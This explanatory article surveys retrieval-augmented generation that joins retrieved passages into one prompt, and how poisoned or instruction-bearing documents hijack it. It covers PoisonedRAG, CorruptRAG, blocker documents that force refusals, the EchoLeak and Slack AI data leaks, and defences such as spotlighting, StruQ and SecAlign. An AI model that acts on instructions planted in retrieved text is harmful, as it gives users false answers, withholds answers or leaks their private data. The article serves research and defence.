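# Retrieval-augmented generation that concatenates all retrieved passages, and how adversarial documents defeat it

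## What concatenating all retrieved passages means

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model passages from a document collection along with the question it has to answer. Without retrieval, a model has only its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training. That knowledge goes out of date and doesn't include a company's private files. Retrieval supplies the missing text when someone asks a question. Search engines with AI-written summaries work this way, and so do many chatbots that answer from manuals or internal documents.

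The simplest RAG design fetches the few passages that best match the question, joins them into one prompt and calls the model once. Researchers often call it "vanilla RAG", but "concatenating RAG" is more descriptive because joining the passages end to end distinguishes it from other designs. It has no defence against hostile passages, which an attacker has written or altered to change the answer, and adds them to the prompt like any others.

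### From the document store to the answer

The pipeline starts with a document store, which may be a copy of Wikipedia, a folder of company files or the index of a web search engine. Software then cuts the documents into passages, or chunks. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. OpenAI's commercial file search tool makes chunks of 800 tokens by default (a token is a word or part of a word), and neighbouring chunks overlap by 400 tokens. The system then retrieves passages rather than whole documents, so a bad paragraph can be retrieved without the rest of its page.

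The retriever then picks passages for the question. A dense retriever uses a neural network to convert every passage in advance into a vector, a list of numbers that roughly captures what the passage is about. When a question arrives, the retriever converts it into a vector too and scores each passage by how similar the two vectors are. An older method, BM25, scores passages by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. Both methods measure how similar a passage is to the question, not whether it is true. They also score each passage separately, so contradicting all the others doesn't lower a passage's score. The k highest-scoring passages, usually five or ten, are called the top-k.

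What remains is to build the prompt and get the answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, write this as a single expression:

r = LLM(i ⊕ q ⊕ p₁ ⊕ … ⊕ pₖ)

Here i is the instruction, for instance a request to answer from the retrieved passages, q is the question, and p₁ to pₖ are the passages. The symbol ⊕ joins two pieces of text into one, LLM(·) is one call to the language model, and r is its response. Some systems put the question after the passages, as in the version in *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026), but the structure is the same. The model gets one string, in which any headings or separators between the passages are just more text. The expression has no term for how far to trust each passage, and no step in it counts how many passages support an answer.

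Xiang and colleagues use the example of asking for the name of the highest mountain. Suppose the retriever returns ten passages for this question. Nine are honest, and several of those name Mount Everest, but the tenth comes from an attacker and names Mount Fuji. Concatenating RAG puts all ten into one string, and the model has to resolve the conflict in a single call, using whatever ways of weighing text it learned in training. If it answers "Mount Fuji", the attacker has determined the answer with one passage out of ten.

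### How the joined prompt became the default

Retrieval does not require joining. Lewis and colleagues, who gave RAG its name, built a system whose generator read one passage at a time. For a question x, the generator computed the probability of an answer y separately for each retrieved passage z, and the system added up the results:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p_η(z | x) · p_θ(y | x, z), with the sum running over the top-k passages z

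The factor p_η(z | x) is the weight that the retriever assigns to the passage, and p_θ(y | x, z) is the probability of the answer when the generator's input is the question and that passage alone. The system concatenated the question with only one passage at a time. A variant repeated the sum for every token of the answer, so one answer could draw on several passages even though each input still contained only one.

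A sum of this kind limits how much one passage can change an answer's probability, whereas joining the passages into one prompt sets no such limit. If each of the ten passages about mountains has a weight of 0.1, the Mount Fuji passage can add at most 0.1 to the probability of "Mount Fuji", however emphatic it is. Each passage that names Everest can add as much to the probability of "Everest". The limit is far from a security guarantee, because the retriever sets the weights, and a passage that imitates the question closely enough can get most of the weight.

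Two months after the RAG paper, Izacard and Grave (2020) introduced Fusion-in-Decoder in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*. Its encoder, the part of the network that reads, processed each passage separately with the question. Its decoder, the part that writes the answer, then drew on all the encoded passages at once. They encoded the passages separately partly to reduce computation. In a joined input the model compares every token with every other, so computation grows with the square of the number of passages, whereas with separate encoding it grows in proportion to that number. This let them use 100 passages, and going from 10 to 100 improved accuracy by 3.5% on one set of questions and 6% on another. They kept the decoder joint so that it could combine evidence from several passages. A system that never brings passages together needs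 another way to answer questions that depend on facts from two of them.

Other systems had already joined passages at the input. *AmbigQA* (2020), published a month before the RAG paper, describes a model that reads the question followed by the top passages, up to a limit of 1,024 tokens. The reader in *Generation-Augmented Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2020) had the same limit, which fit 7.8 passages on average. Choudhary and colleagues describe current practice well when they present the joined prompt as the standard pipeline, but citing Lewis and colleagues for it is a rather loose account of the history.

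In all of these systems, the developers trained the model for the task. Putting all the passages in one prompt became more attractive once people wanted to use large general-purpose models that they could reach only through a provider's interface and could not retrain, though developers did not settle on this method immediately. In March 2022, Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues, in *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*, prompted an unchanged model of 280 billion parameters with each of 50 paragraphs separately, drew four answers from each, and chose among the 200 answers by score. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (October 2022) describes the simpler method of concatenating the top passages and putting them before the question.

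In January 2023, Shi, Min and colleagues considered concatenating all retrieved passages in *REPLUG*, but rejected it because the context window, the maximum length of text a model accepts, limited how many passages would fit. Instead, they ran the model once per passage and averaged the predictions using weights from the retriever, much as Lewis and colleagues had done. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, placed a single document in the prompt of an unchanged model and said in a footnote that supporting several would be conceptually simple.

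Software libraries then packaged simple concatenation. LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, called it "stuffing". *CombineDocuments Chains*, a page of LangChain's early documentation, lists stuffing as the simplest method. It says that stuffing needs only one model call and gives the model all the data at once, and that its main drawback is the limited context length. That limit is now less restrictive, and OpenAI's file search by default adds up to 20 chunks of 800 tokens each to the context. The total of 16,000 tokens is more than fifteen times what the reader models of 2020 could take in. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, ranks text concatenation as the easiest way to combine retrieval with a model, because it happens outside the model and requires no knowledge of its architecture.

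Joining all the passages in one prompt seems to have prevailed because it is convenient and context windows have grown longer, but it is no longer the only pattern. LangChain still presents a two-step chain with a single model call as fast and effective for simple queries. In another current LangChain tutorial, the system writes each retrieved chunk to a file and hands it to a separate subagent (a further model call with its own context), mainly to keep the main model's context uncluttered. LangChain also warns there that retrieved chunks share the context window with the developer's prompt, and that a model may follow instructions it finds in them.

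### What the attacker controls

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that an attacker can target such a system by controlling some of the text that the retriever may fetch, without changing the model or the user's query. The hostile passage may contain instructions for the model or false evidence about the question.

Xiang and colleagues turn this into a threat model, an explicit statement of what the attacker can do. The attacker controls up to k′ of the k retrieved passages and can give them any content and any rank. The number k′ is called the corruption budget. In passage injection, the attacker adds k′ new passages, which push the k′ lowest-ranked honest passages out of the top k. The other honest passages keep their text and relative order. In passage modification, the attacker rewrites any k′ of the passages that the retriever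 would have returned anyway, which can do more damage with the same budget. With ten passages about mountains and a budget of one, injection removes the tenth-ranked passage, which probably added little, while modification can replace the clearest passage about Everest with the one about Fuji.

The attacker may also know the whole system, including the model's weights, the document collection, the user's question and the details of any defence. Few real attackers know that much, but the threat model includes this assumption because a defence that withstands such an attacker does not depend on secrecy. The threat model also assumes that the hostile passages reach the top-k, so results under it describe what happens after retrieval and don't measure how often an attacker gets passages retrieved.

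Experiments usually let the attacker control only one of ten retrieved passages. Xiang and colleagues justify this limit by pointing to web search, where an attacker would struggle to take over most of a trusted engine's top results. Choudhary and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker controls less than half of the retrieved passages and can add text but not delete it. The web search argument is weaker for obscure questions, because there are few legitimate pages to fill the ten places.

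The attacker's budget also has to stay small for a logical reason. Suppose that three passages name Everest, four name Fuji and three are irrelevant, and that the attacker can write up to four passages. The right answer could be Everest, if the attacker wrote the four passages about Fuji, or Fuji, if the attacker wrote the three about Everest. The prompt is identical in both cases, so a method that uses only the passages must treat them alike and can't get both right. The same reasoning applies whenever hostile passages equal or outnumber the useful ones.

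Robustness depends on how many honest passages help answer the question. If only one of nine honest passages names Everest, a single hostile passage produces a tie, even though the attacker controls a tenth of the text. Xiang and colleagues accept that some questions have no robust answer even when the attacker's budget is small. Choudhary and colleagues assume that at least two honest passages support the correct answer.

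The limit is on what the passages alone can establish. A model that learned in training that Everest is the highest mountain could reject Fuji no matter how many passages named it. Xiang and colleagues exclude such knowledge, reasoning that a system that could rely on it would not need retrieval. They also exclude ranks and timestamps because attackers can manipulate them. Excluding what the model learned in training is reasonable for a question about last week's news, but stricter than necessary for the mountain question, where that knowledge could well break the tie.

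### How researchers measure the damage

Four measures recur in the experiments. Clean accuracy is the share of questions that the system answers correctly when no passage is adversarial. Robust accuracy is the share it answers correctly under a particular attack. The attack success rate is the share for which it gives the attacker's chosen answer. Certified accuracy is the share for which researchers can prove that the answer stays correct whatever the attacker writes within the budget.

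Robust accuracy and attack success rate look like two halves of a whole, but they need not add up to 100%. Imagine 100 questions under attack:

| What the response contains | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Only the correct answer | 40 |
| Only the attacker's answer | 35 |
| Both answers | 5 |
| Neither answer | 20 |

Choudhary and colleagues count a response as correct only if it contains the right answer and not the attacker's, and they count the attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears. By those rules, robust accuracy and the attack success rate are both 40%. The remaining 20% of responses name a third mountain or decline to answer. Xiang and colleagues count a response as correct whenever it contains the right answer, which would raise robust accuracy to 45% on the same responses.

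The attack success rate can greatly understate the harm. In one test of concatenating RAG by Xiang and colleagues, which used the small open model Mistral-7B and one hostile passage in ten, robust accuracy was 5% and the attack success rate was 66%. At least 29 of the 100 responses were therefore wrong in some way that the attacker had not chosen.

Robust accuracy may look high only because the attack was weak. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by covering every possible attack within a given budget. Researchers determine all the responses such an attacker could cause, and they count a question only if all of them are correct. Certified accuracy can therefore never exceed robust accuracy under an actual attack with the same budget. Xiang and colleagues treat concatenating RAG as having no certified accuracy, because even one malicious passage enters the same prompt as all the others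 and nothing limits its effect on the response. Isolate-then-aggregate designs can be certified because they answer from separate groups of passages and combine the answers so that each group has limited weight.

Most of the figures come from three datasets:

- Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google's search engine; the version for open-domain question answering, as Izacard and Grave describe it, keeps only those with answers of at most five tokens.
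- RealtimeQA asks about recent news, which a model's training often predates. Llama-2-7B, another small open model, answered 2% of its questions correctly without retrieval and 61% with ten passages in the tests by Xiang and colleagues.
- HotpotQA contains multi-hop questions, whose answers need facts from two or more passages. An example that Lazaridou and colleagues quote asks how a certain woman's mother was related to the man who was emperor of Ethiopia from 1930 to 1974.

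Xiang et al. and Choudhary et al. each test on 100 questions per question-answering dataset, partly because certification takes a lot of computation. Each question therefore counts for one percentage point, and a difference of three or four points between two systems may well be due to chance.

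## How a hostile document gets into the prompt

Xiang and colleagues begin their analysis with hostile passages already among the top-k. Before that, an attacker has to get text into the document store and past the retriever. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, set two conditions for a successful attack. The system must select the hostile passage for the prompt, and the passage must then lead the model to the attacker's answer. As a rough formula:

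P(success) ≈ P(retrieved) × P(adopted, given retrieved)

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, measured both factors on 921 questions from Natural Questions, using a collection of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. For each question, a language model wrote one false passage of 80 to 120 words in the style of the collection, and Korn added it without trying to improve its ranking. The retriever placed it in the top ten for about 61.5% of the questions. In those cases, concatenating RAG, running on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, gave the false answer 52.1% of the time. Over all questions, the system gave the false answer 32.8% of the time. This is slightly more than the product of the two rates, about 32%, because the model sometimes gave the same wrong answer without the false passage in its prompt. By these figures, it did so on about 2% of the questions where the passage stayed out of the prompt.

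Korn then tried a passage from an attack called CorruptRAG. The passage opens with the question itself, and the retriever returned it almost every time. Success rose by 50.2 points to 83.0%, but better retrieval explains only part of the increase, because the new passage was also worded more persuasively. To separate the two effects, Korn looked at the questions for which the retriever had returned both the plain passage and the CorruptRAG one in their separate runs. On those questions, CorruptRAG's success rate was 32.2 points higher, and Korn attributed the remaining 18.0 points to retrieval. The plain passage already reached the prompt six times in ten, which limited the gain from better retrieval. On a topic with more competing pages, an attacker would probably gain more from better ranking.

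### Why retrievers favour text that repeats the question

A dense retriever learns to give similar vectors to a question and the passages that answer it. A false answer usually has the same subject and sentence structure as a true one. "Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in the world" differs from the correct statement by one name, so it matches the question about the highest mountain nearly as well. Copying the question into the passage brings the two vectors closer still, and the copied words directly raise the passage's BM25 score. The retriever computes the vector from the text alone, so a sentence gets the same score whether an encyclopaedia editor or an anonymous visitor wrote it.

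In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found this weakness in all three retrievers they compared. They trace it to training that rewards similarity to correct passages and never includes hostile ones. In their main experiments, the attacker adds five passages per question and the system retrieves five. Passages from PoisonedRAG, a widely studied attack that puts the question in front of a false passage, filled 96% of the retrieved places on Natural Questions.

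An attack's success also depends on how the system compares vectors. Cosine similarity depends only on their direction, whereas the dot product also grows with their length, so an attacker who can run the retriever can search for text with an unusually long vector. Zhang and colleagues tested Phantom, an attack that makes a system refuse any question containing a chosen word. On Natural Questions, its passages took none of the places under cosine similarity and 95% under the dot product. Cosine similarity removes the advantage of a long vector, but it does little against an attacker who repeats the question, since PoisonedRAG took its 96% under cosine similarity.

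Repeating the question works best if the attacker can guess how people will phrase it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (*Confundo*, 2026) found that rewording the questions cut the success of four older attacks by a further 40–50%. But Zhang and colleagues saw almost no effect when they had a language model reword each question before retrieval: PoisonedRAG's success rate stayed at 62% and CorruptRAG's fell from 88% to 83%. The results may differ because Hu and colleagues allowed the attacker only one hostile passage per question, so a single miss ended the attack, while Zhang and colleagues allowed five.

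### Routes into the collection

Korn lists three ways for an attacker to get text into the collection: editing a wiki page, uploading a document to a shared repository, and compromising a source that feeds the collection. In a company, the second could just mean saving a file in a folder that the assistant indexes. If the assistant searches a mailbox, anyone who knows the address can add text by sending a message. Attackers could exploit EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers disclosed in 2025, this way. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot even query the target system, but hides a short hostile text in an otherwise harmless document and waits for the system to collect it.

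The open web is the widest entrance for hostile documents, though its best-known failure involved no attacker. In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes above some search results, advised putting glue on pizza to keep the cheese in place. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* traced the advice to an 11-year-old post on the discussion site Reddit. In *AI Overviews*, its own account of that week, Google blamed sarcastic and "troll-y" forum content. The post's author could not have been targeting a product that did not yet exist, but the post still met both conditions, because it matched the question and the model repeated it as advice.

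The same account describes what Google calls a "data void", a topic on which the web has little good material. Hardly anyone had written seriously about how many rocks a person should eat, so the AI Overview relied on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. An attacker can look for such gaps, or create one by making up a topic.

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, described a test of this in 2026 in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He published an article on his low-traffic personal website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He invented the contest and put himself first. Within 24 hours, he said, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to anyone who asked. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that search interest in the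 topic was a flat line, which made it easy to dominate.

Germain's test was a journalist's demonstration, done with the consent of the real colleagues he named. It shows that one page can be enough when it has no competitors, but it gives no success rate and can't show how well the trick would work on a question that thousands of pages answer. Google's spam policy now explicitly covers attempts to manipulate generative AI responses as well as search rankings. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates this wording to May 15, 2026 and reports that it clarified existing rules without adding new ones.

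### Competition from honest passages

Zhang and colleagues tested how adding correct passages to the collection affects the attacks. For each of 100 questions from Natural Questions, they added 5 or 30 correct passages and repeated the attacks. GPT-4o-mini wrote these passages and answered the questions.

| Correct passages added per question | Places taken by PoisonedRAG | Success of PoisonedRAG | Places taken by CorruptRAG | Success of CorruptRAG |
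|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 62% | 95% | 88% |
| 5 | 48% | 11% | 40% | 50% |
| 30 | 19% | 3% | 17% | 20% |

The largest "expanded" dataset has only about 0.1% more texts than the original (2,684,468, up from 2,681,468). The experiment varied the number of honest passages competing for the same five places, so it doesn't show that large collections are safer. Collection size alone seems to matter much less than the number of competing passages. The collection for MS-MARCO, a set of questions from Bing searches, has more than three times as many texts as the one for Natural Questions, and PoisonedRAG still took 93% of the places there. This is only a rough comparison because the two datasets differ in other ways.

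Zhang and colleagues also put the question at the start of each added passage, exactly as the attacker does, which gave these passages an advantage that honest text rarely has. Ordinary pages would compete less well, although a page of frequently asked questions comes close.

Competition reduced both factors in the formula. With five added passages, PoisonedRAG still held 48% of the places, so at least 48% of the questions had a hostile passage in the prompt. The attack succeeded on only 11% of questions, so the model adopted the false answer in at most about 23% of the cases where a hostile passage was present. Without the added passages, that share was at least 62%. Adding honest passages therefore helps even when hostile ones still reach the prompt. CorruptRAG held up better with a similar share of the places, which again suggests that its wording is the reason.

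### Chunking

In most experiments the hostile text is a single short passage, and the system stores it whole. Real systems cut documents into chunks, and a boundary can fall in the middle of the hostile text. The copied question might then end up in one chunk and the false answer in the next. Without the question, the chunk with the false answer is less likely to be retrieved, and the chunk with the question contains nothing that would mislead the model.

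Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured the loss for 100 hostile documents per attack by comparing each document's best chunk with the whole document:

retention = (highest similarity of any chunk to the question) ÷ (similarity of the whole document to the question)

A retention of 1 means that chunking did not reduce the document's chances of getting into the prompt. PoisonedRAG documents had a median retention of 0.319 with 128-character chunks and about 0.7 with 512-character chunks.

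These chunks are very short, since 128 characters is only about twenty English words. The default chunks in OpenAI's file search are far longer and overlap by half, so any hostile text of up to 400 tokens fits whole into at least one chunk, and splitting would offer little protection. Large chunks can still weaken a hostile text by surrounding it with unrelated material, but only if the attacker has hidden it in someone else's document or padded it. An attacker who writes the whole document can keep all of it on topic.

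Attackers can also write hostile texts that still work when a random cut leaves only one part, and Hu and colleagues trained a small language model to do this. In a system with 128-token chunks and the top three passages in the prompt, these texts succeeded on 88% of questions about Harry Potter, compared with 54% for the best older attack. They averaged about 31 words, compared with 115 for the older attack, so they were less likely to be split between chunks.

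### Reranking

Many systems add a second model, called a reranker. Unlike the retriever, it processes the question and a passage together, so it can compare them in detail. This is too slow to do for a whole collection, so the retriever first picks a shortlist.

Yang and colleagues had the retriever select 100 candidate passages and a reranker, trained only on ordinary questions and documents, choose the final five. They tested this on 500 questions from Natural Questions, with five hostile passages per question and the open model Llama3-8B writing the answers. The reranker cut the share of final places held by PoisonedRAG's passages from 91% to 24%, and the attack's success rate from 72.6% to 34.8%. Accuracy without an attack rose from 33.4% to 37.4%.

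The reranker may not account for all of the improvement. Before reranking, Yang and colleagues appended the question to every candidate, which cancelled the advantage of hostile passages that already contained it. Their results suggest this step mattered a great deal. A formulaic version of CorruptRAG, which relies on the copied question, fell from 85.8% to 3.0%, while plain disinformation that wasn't tailored for retrieval fell only from 37.0% to 27.6%.

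When Nie and colleagues added chunking and reranking together, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions with GPT-4o fell from 88.2% to 13.25%, but this result can't show how much each contributed. They then built an attack to withstand both, and it succeeded on 92.2% of the questions. Its success rate dropped to 61.3% without the part that prepares for shifting chunk boundaries, and to 55.8% without the part that targets the reranker. Chunking and reranking are therefore each an obstacle to an attacker who ignores that step.

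Yang and colleagues also adapted their attack to the reranker. They wrote more coherent false passages and then changed about 1% of the characters, which brought the success rate back to 72.2%, almost exactly the rate PoisonedRAG had achieved without a reranker. The character changes required access to the reranker's parameters, but the rewritten passages alone reached 63.0%. With only one hostile passage per question, the full attack still succeeded on 58.6% of questions.

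A reranker can keep a hostile passage out of the prompt only if it chooses from more passages than the prompt will include. Hu and colleagues used one only to reorder the passages that the system had already retrieved, so every hostile passage among them stayed in the prompt. Their attack still succeeded on 78% of questions, down from 88% without reranking.

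## Passages that contain instructions

A hostile passage can contain a command to ignore the other passages and answer "Mount Fuji", rather than an argument that Mount Fuji is the highest mountain. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named this attack indirect prompt injection. Researchers already knew of direct prompt injection, in which someone types such a command into a chatbot. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves the command in a web page, an email or a file, and the system later retrieves it into somebody else's prompt.

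Greshake and colleagues compared acting on retrieved text to running a stranger's program. They tested the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the page open in the user's browser. The chatbot followed commands on the page even when the user could not see them. The attack takes little technical skill, because the attacker writes the command in plain language.

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. A database, for example, can accept a customer's name in a separate field and never run it as a command. A language model lacks this separation because it receives the joined prompt as one sequence of tokens and processes them all in the same way. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, call this a structural limitation. They add that it can cause trouble even without an attacker,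 when a model acts on a request that a document's writer meant for human readers.

A model learns only through training to treat some of the sequence as commands and the rest as material. *StruQ* (2024), which proposes a defence, traces the problem to instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to follow instructions. Standard instruction tuning teaches models to follow them wherever they appear, and models that never learned to follow instructions are not susceptible.

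Commercial models get some help from special tokens that mark the start of the developer's system message, the user's message and the output of tools such as web search. But these labels are part of the same sequence as the text, and they work only as well as the model has learned to use them. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), models now learn to trust system and user messages more than tool output, partly from training designed for the purpose and partly from ordinary conversation data, in which the replies nearly always comply with the system message. This ranking helps only if the text is labelled correctly. A RAG system that puts the question and the passages together in the user's message gives a stranger's web page the same standing as the user's own words.

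### A chosen answer

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced CorruptRAG in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and also measured a plain injection attack for comparison. They built each hostile text from the question and an instruction to give the attacker's answer. They added one per question, for 100 questions from each dataset, and the system retrieved five passages.

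| Model answering | Attack success on Natural Questions | Attack success on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76% | 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 78% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 78% | 93% |

Much of the gap between the two datasets seems to come from retrieval. The retriever returned the hostile text for every HotpotQA question but for only 90% of Natural Questions. If the attack worked only when the text was in the prompt, its success rate in those cases was about 74% to 94% on Natural Questions, close to the HotpotQA range. One hostile passage among the five in the prompt was therefore usually enough to determine the answer. An instruction was also more effective than a single plain false passage, which succeeded on 52% to 69% of the Natural Questions set. CorruptRAG's own false claims were more effective than either.

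OpenAI has since replaced all four models, so the table is a record of how models from 2023 and 2024 behaved.

### A refusal

An attacker may want the system to give no answer. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) describes "blocker" documents, which make a system refuse to answer a particular question. A business owner could use one to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries, and someone with a criminal record could suppress answers that draw on old news reports. A refusal is less conspicuous than a false answer because it contains nothing to fact-check and models often decline questions anyway.

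They tested six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters in systems that retrieved five passages, adding one blocker document per question. A question counted as jammed if the system answered it before the attack but not afterwards. The simplest blocker contained an instruction to reply that the context lacked the necessary information. With one of the two retrievers they tested, it jammed 73% to 87% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset, depending on the model, and 56% to 79% of those from MS-MARCO. Instructions to refuse on safety grounds were less reliable, jamming 21% to 82% of the Natural Questions set in the same set-up.

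Shafran and colleagues also built blockers that contained no instructions, using an automated search for strings of tokens that made the system's response resemble a refusal. With the same retriever, strings aimed at an "I don't know" response jammed 34% to 67% of Natural Questions queries. A defender can find these strings easily because they look like gibberish. Their average perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, was 291, compared with 16 for ordinary passages. They also transferred poorly to other models, and those built for the small models jammed at most 13% of questions on eight larger ones from 2024. When the attack targeted GPT-4o and two smaller commercial models directly, it jammed between one and three questions out of ten, a sample too small to establish a rate.

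Safety training may make refusals easier to provoke. Of three 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2-7B had the best overall score on a trustworthiness benchmark and was also the easiest to jam. Shafran and colleagues offer this explanation, and it is plausible because an attacker can trigger the refusals that a model was trained to give when in doubt. However, three models are too few to establish a trend.

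### Leaked data

Some assistants retrieve private documents, and concatenating the retrieved passages puts these documents in the same prompt as the hostile passage. Attackers could exploit this through EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their email, files and chat history. Aim Labs, the research team that found the flaw, describes it in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025).

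The attack began with an email sent to an employee from outside the company. The employee did not have to open it, reply or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, the retriever could fetch part of the email along with internal documents. The researchers made this likely by writing a long email with sections on many office topics. Chunking weakens many hostile texts, but it helped this one because each chunk matched a different set of questions.

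Instructions in the email then led the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and include it in a web address in the answer. The user's browser contacted that address automatically, sending the information to the attacker. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions missed these because they read like ordinary requests to the recipient. The company's restrictions on outgoing links and images also failed.

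Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text causes a model to use trusted data without the user's consent. Copilot could apply the email's instructions to the other retrieved documents because they were all in the same prompt. If Copilot had processed the email in a separate call, that call would have contained no other retrieved documents.

Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on customers, so EchoLeak is evidence only that theft was possible in a widely used product.

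Other systems have had similar flaws. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier demonstration against Slack AI, the assistant in a workplace messaging service. The attacker posted an instruction in a public channel, and Slack AI retrieved it together with a confidential message from a private one. Its answer included a link containing the confidential text, and the attack worked only if the user clicked the link. A later attack, ShadowLeak, used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which can read a user's Gmail and browse the web. The research service itself sent the request containing the data, so the victim's own security software might never have recorded it.

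### Marking the retrieved text

Developers can try to defend the joined prompt without changing the model. Warning the model not to follow instructions in the data helps only a little. *StruQ* compares several additions to the prompt on the open model Llama-7B, using a hand-written attack that imitated the prompt's section headings. The attack succeeded 96% of the time with no defence, 85% with quotation marks around the data, and 83% with a warning before it. An example of the correct behaviour reduced the rate to 48%, and repeating the original instruction after the data reduced it to 39%. In the RAG tests by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, a warning reduced the success rate of injection from 78% to 63%.

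Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed marking the untrusted text more thoroughly and explaining the marks to the model, a method they called "spotlighting". They tested three versions on 1,000 synthetic documents that each contained a command to drop the task and reply with a single keyword.

- Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the document. With GPT-3.5-Turbo it cut the attack's success by about half, from around 60%. An attacker who learns which symbols the system uses can insert them too.
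- Datamarking replaces every space in the document with a special character, so the mark runs through the whole text. When the task was to answer questions about a document, the attack succeeded 8% of the time with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1% with GPT-4.
- Encoding converts the document into a code such as base64, which represents text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, and the model has to decode it. With GPT-3.5-Turbo the attack never succeeded in a summarising task and succeeded 1.8% of the time in question answering.

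Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance on four standard language tasks, but encoding reduced it sharply. GPT-4 handled encoded text well on most tasks. The near-zero attack success rates for encoding were measured on GPT-3.5-Turbo, so some of the protection may have come from the model's failure to decode the command. The test also used a simple attack with a fixed goal, and the system processed one document rather than several conflicting passages.

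The reason spotlighting works is in some doubt. Hines and colleagues intended the marks as a continuous signal of where the text came from. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports tests of a version for Google's Gemini models that inserts a marker into emails every eight characters, but it attributes the effect mainly to the markers breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an attack, which made the model less likely to act on them. If so, the defence depends on how a command is written, and the paper predicts that it will do poorly against attacks in some languages.

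Microsoft (2025) combines spotlighting with other protections, including detection tools, requests for the user's consent and blocks on known ways of sending data out. The last two can limit the damage after the model has followed a hostile instruction. They help much less when the only harm is a wrong answer from a question-answering system.

### Training models to rank instructions

Training can help a model distinguish commands from data more reliably. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize system messages over user messages, and user messages over tool output. The model still had to follow user instructions that agreed with the system message. The training was stricter for web search, where they used another model to insert commands into search results and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if those commands were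 absent.

The training worked much better than writing the same order of priority into the system message. The largest gain in robustness, 63%, came from a test in which attackers tried to extract the system message, so it does not measure the gain for retrieved text. The trained model also refused or ignored more harmless requests, particularly ones that resembled attacks. Wallace and colleagues thought it was probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels of priority.

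*StruQ* makes a simpler division, between one instruction and one block of data. Ordinary software separates the two with reserved tokens and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data. The model then learns from examples, up to half of which have a second instruction in the data section that the correct response ignores. On Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, this reduced the success rate of every hand-written attack to 2% or less and hardly changed the quality of ordinary responses.

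Automated attacks did better. One attack, in which a second model repeatedly rewrote the injected text, succeeded 9% of the time on Llama and 36% on Mistral. Another, which used the target model's gradients to choose the text, succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral. It requires the model's weights and about 256,000 queries per example, so it is closer to a worst case than to what most attackers could do against a commercial service.

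Chen and colleagues attribute this weakness to the training objective. Let x be an input that contains an injected command, y_w the response to the developer's instruction and y_l the response to the injected one. StruQ's training minimises

L = −log p(y_w | x)

This training makes the good response, y_w, more likely but never shows the model the bad one, y_l. In a classifier with two labels, raising the probability of one lowers the other, but a language model has so many possible responses that y_l can remain fairly likely while y_w gains. SecAlign therefore shows the model both responses and trains it to prefer y_w. After this training, hand-written attacks never succeeded, automated ones mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, and response quality fell only slightly.

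Shafran and colleagues put both defences into a RAG system and measured how often blocker documents produced an "I don't know" response:

| Model | Type of blocker | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Instruction | 45% | 60% | 5% |
| Llama-7B | Optimised string | 60% | 80% | 15% |
| Llama-3-8B | Instruction | 55% | 15% | 5% |
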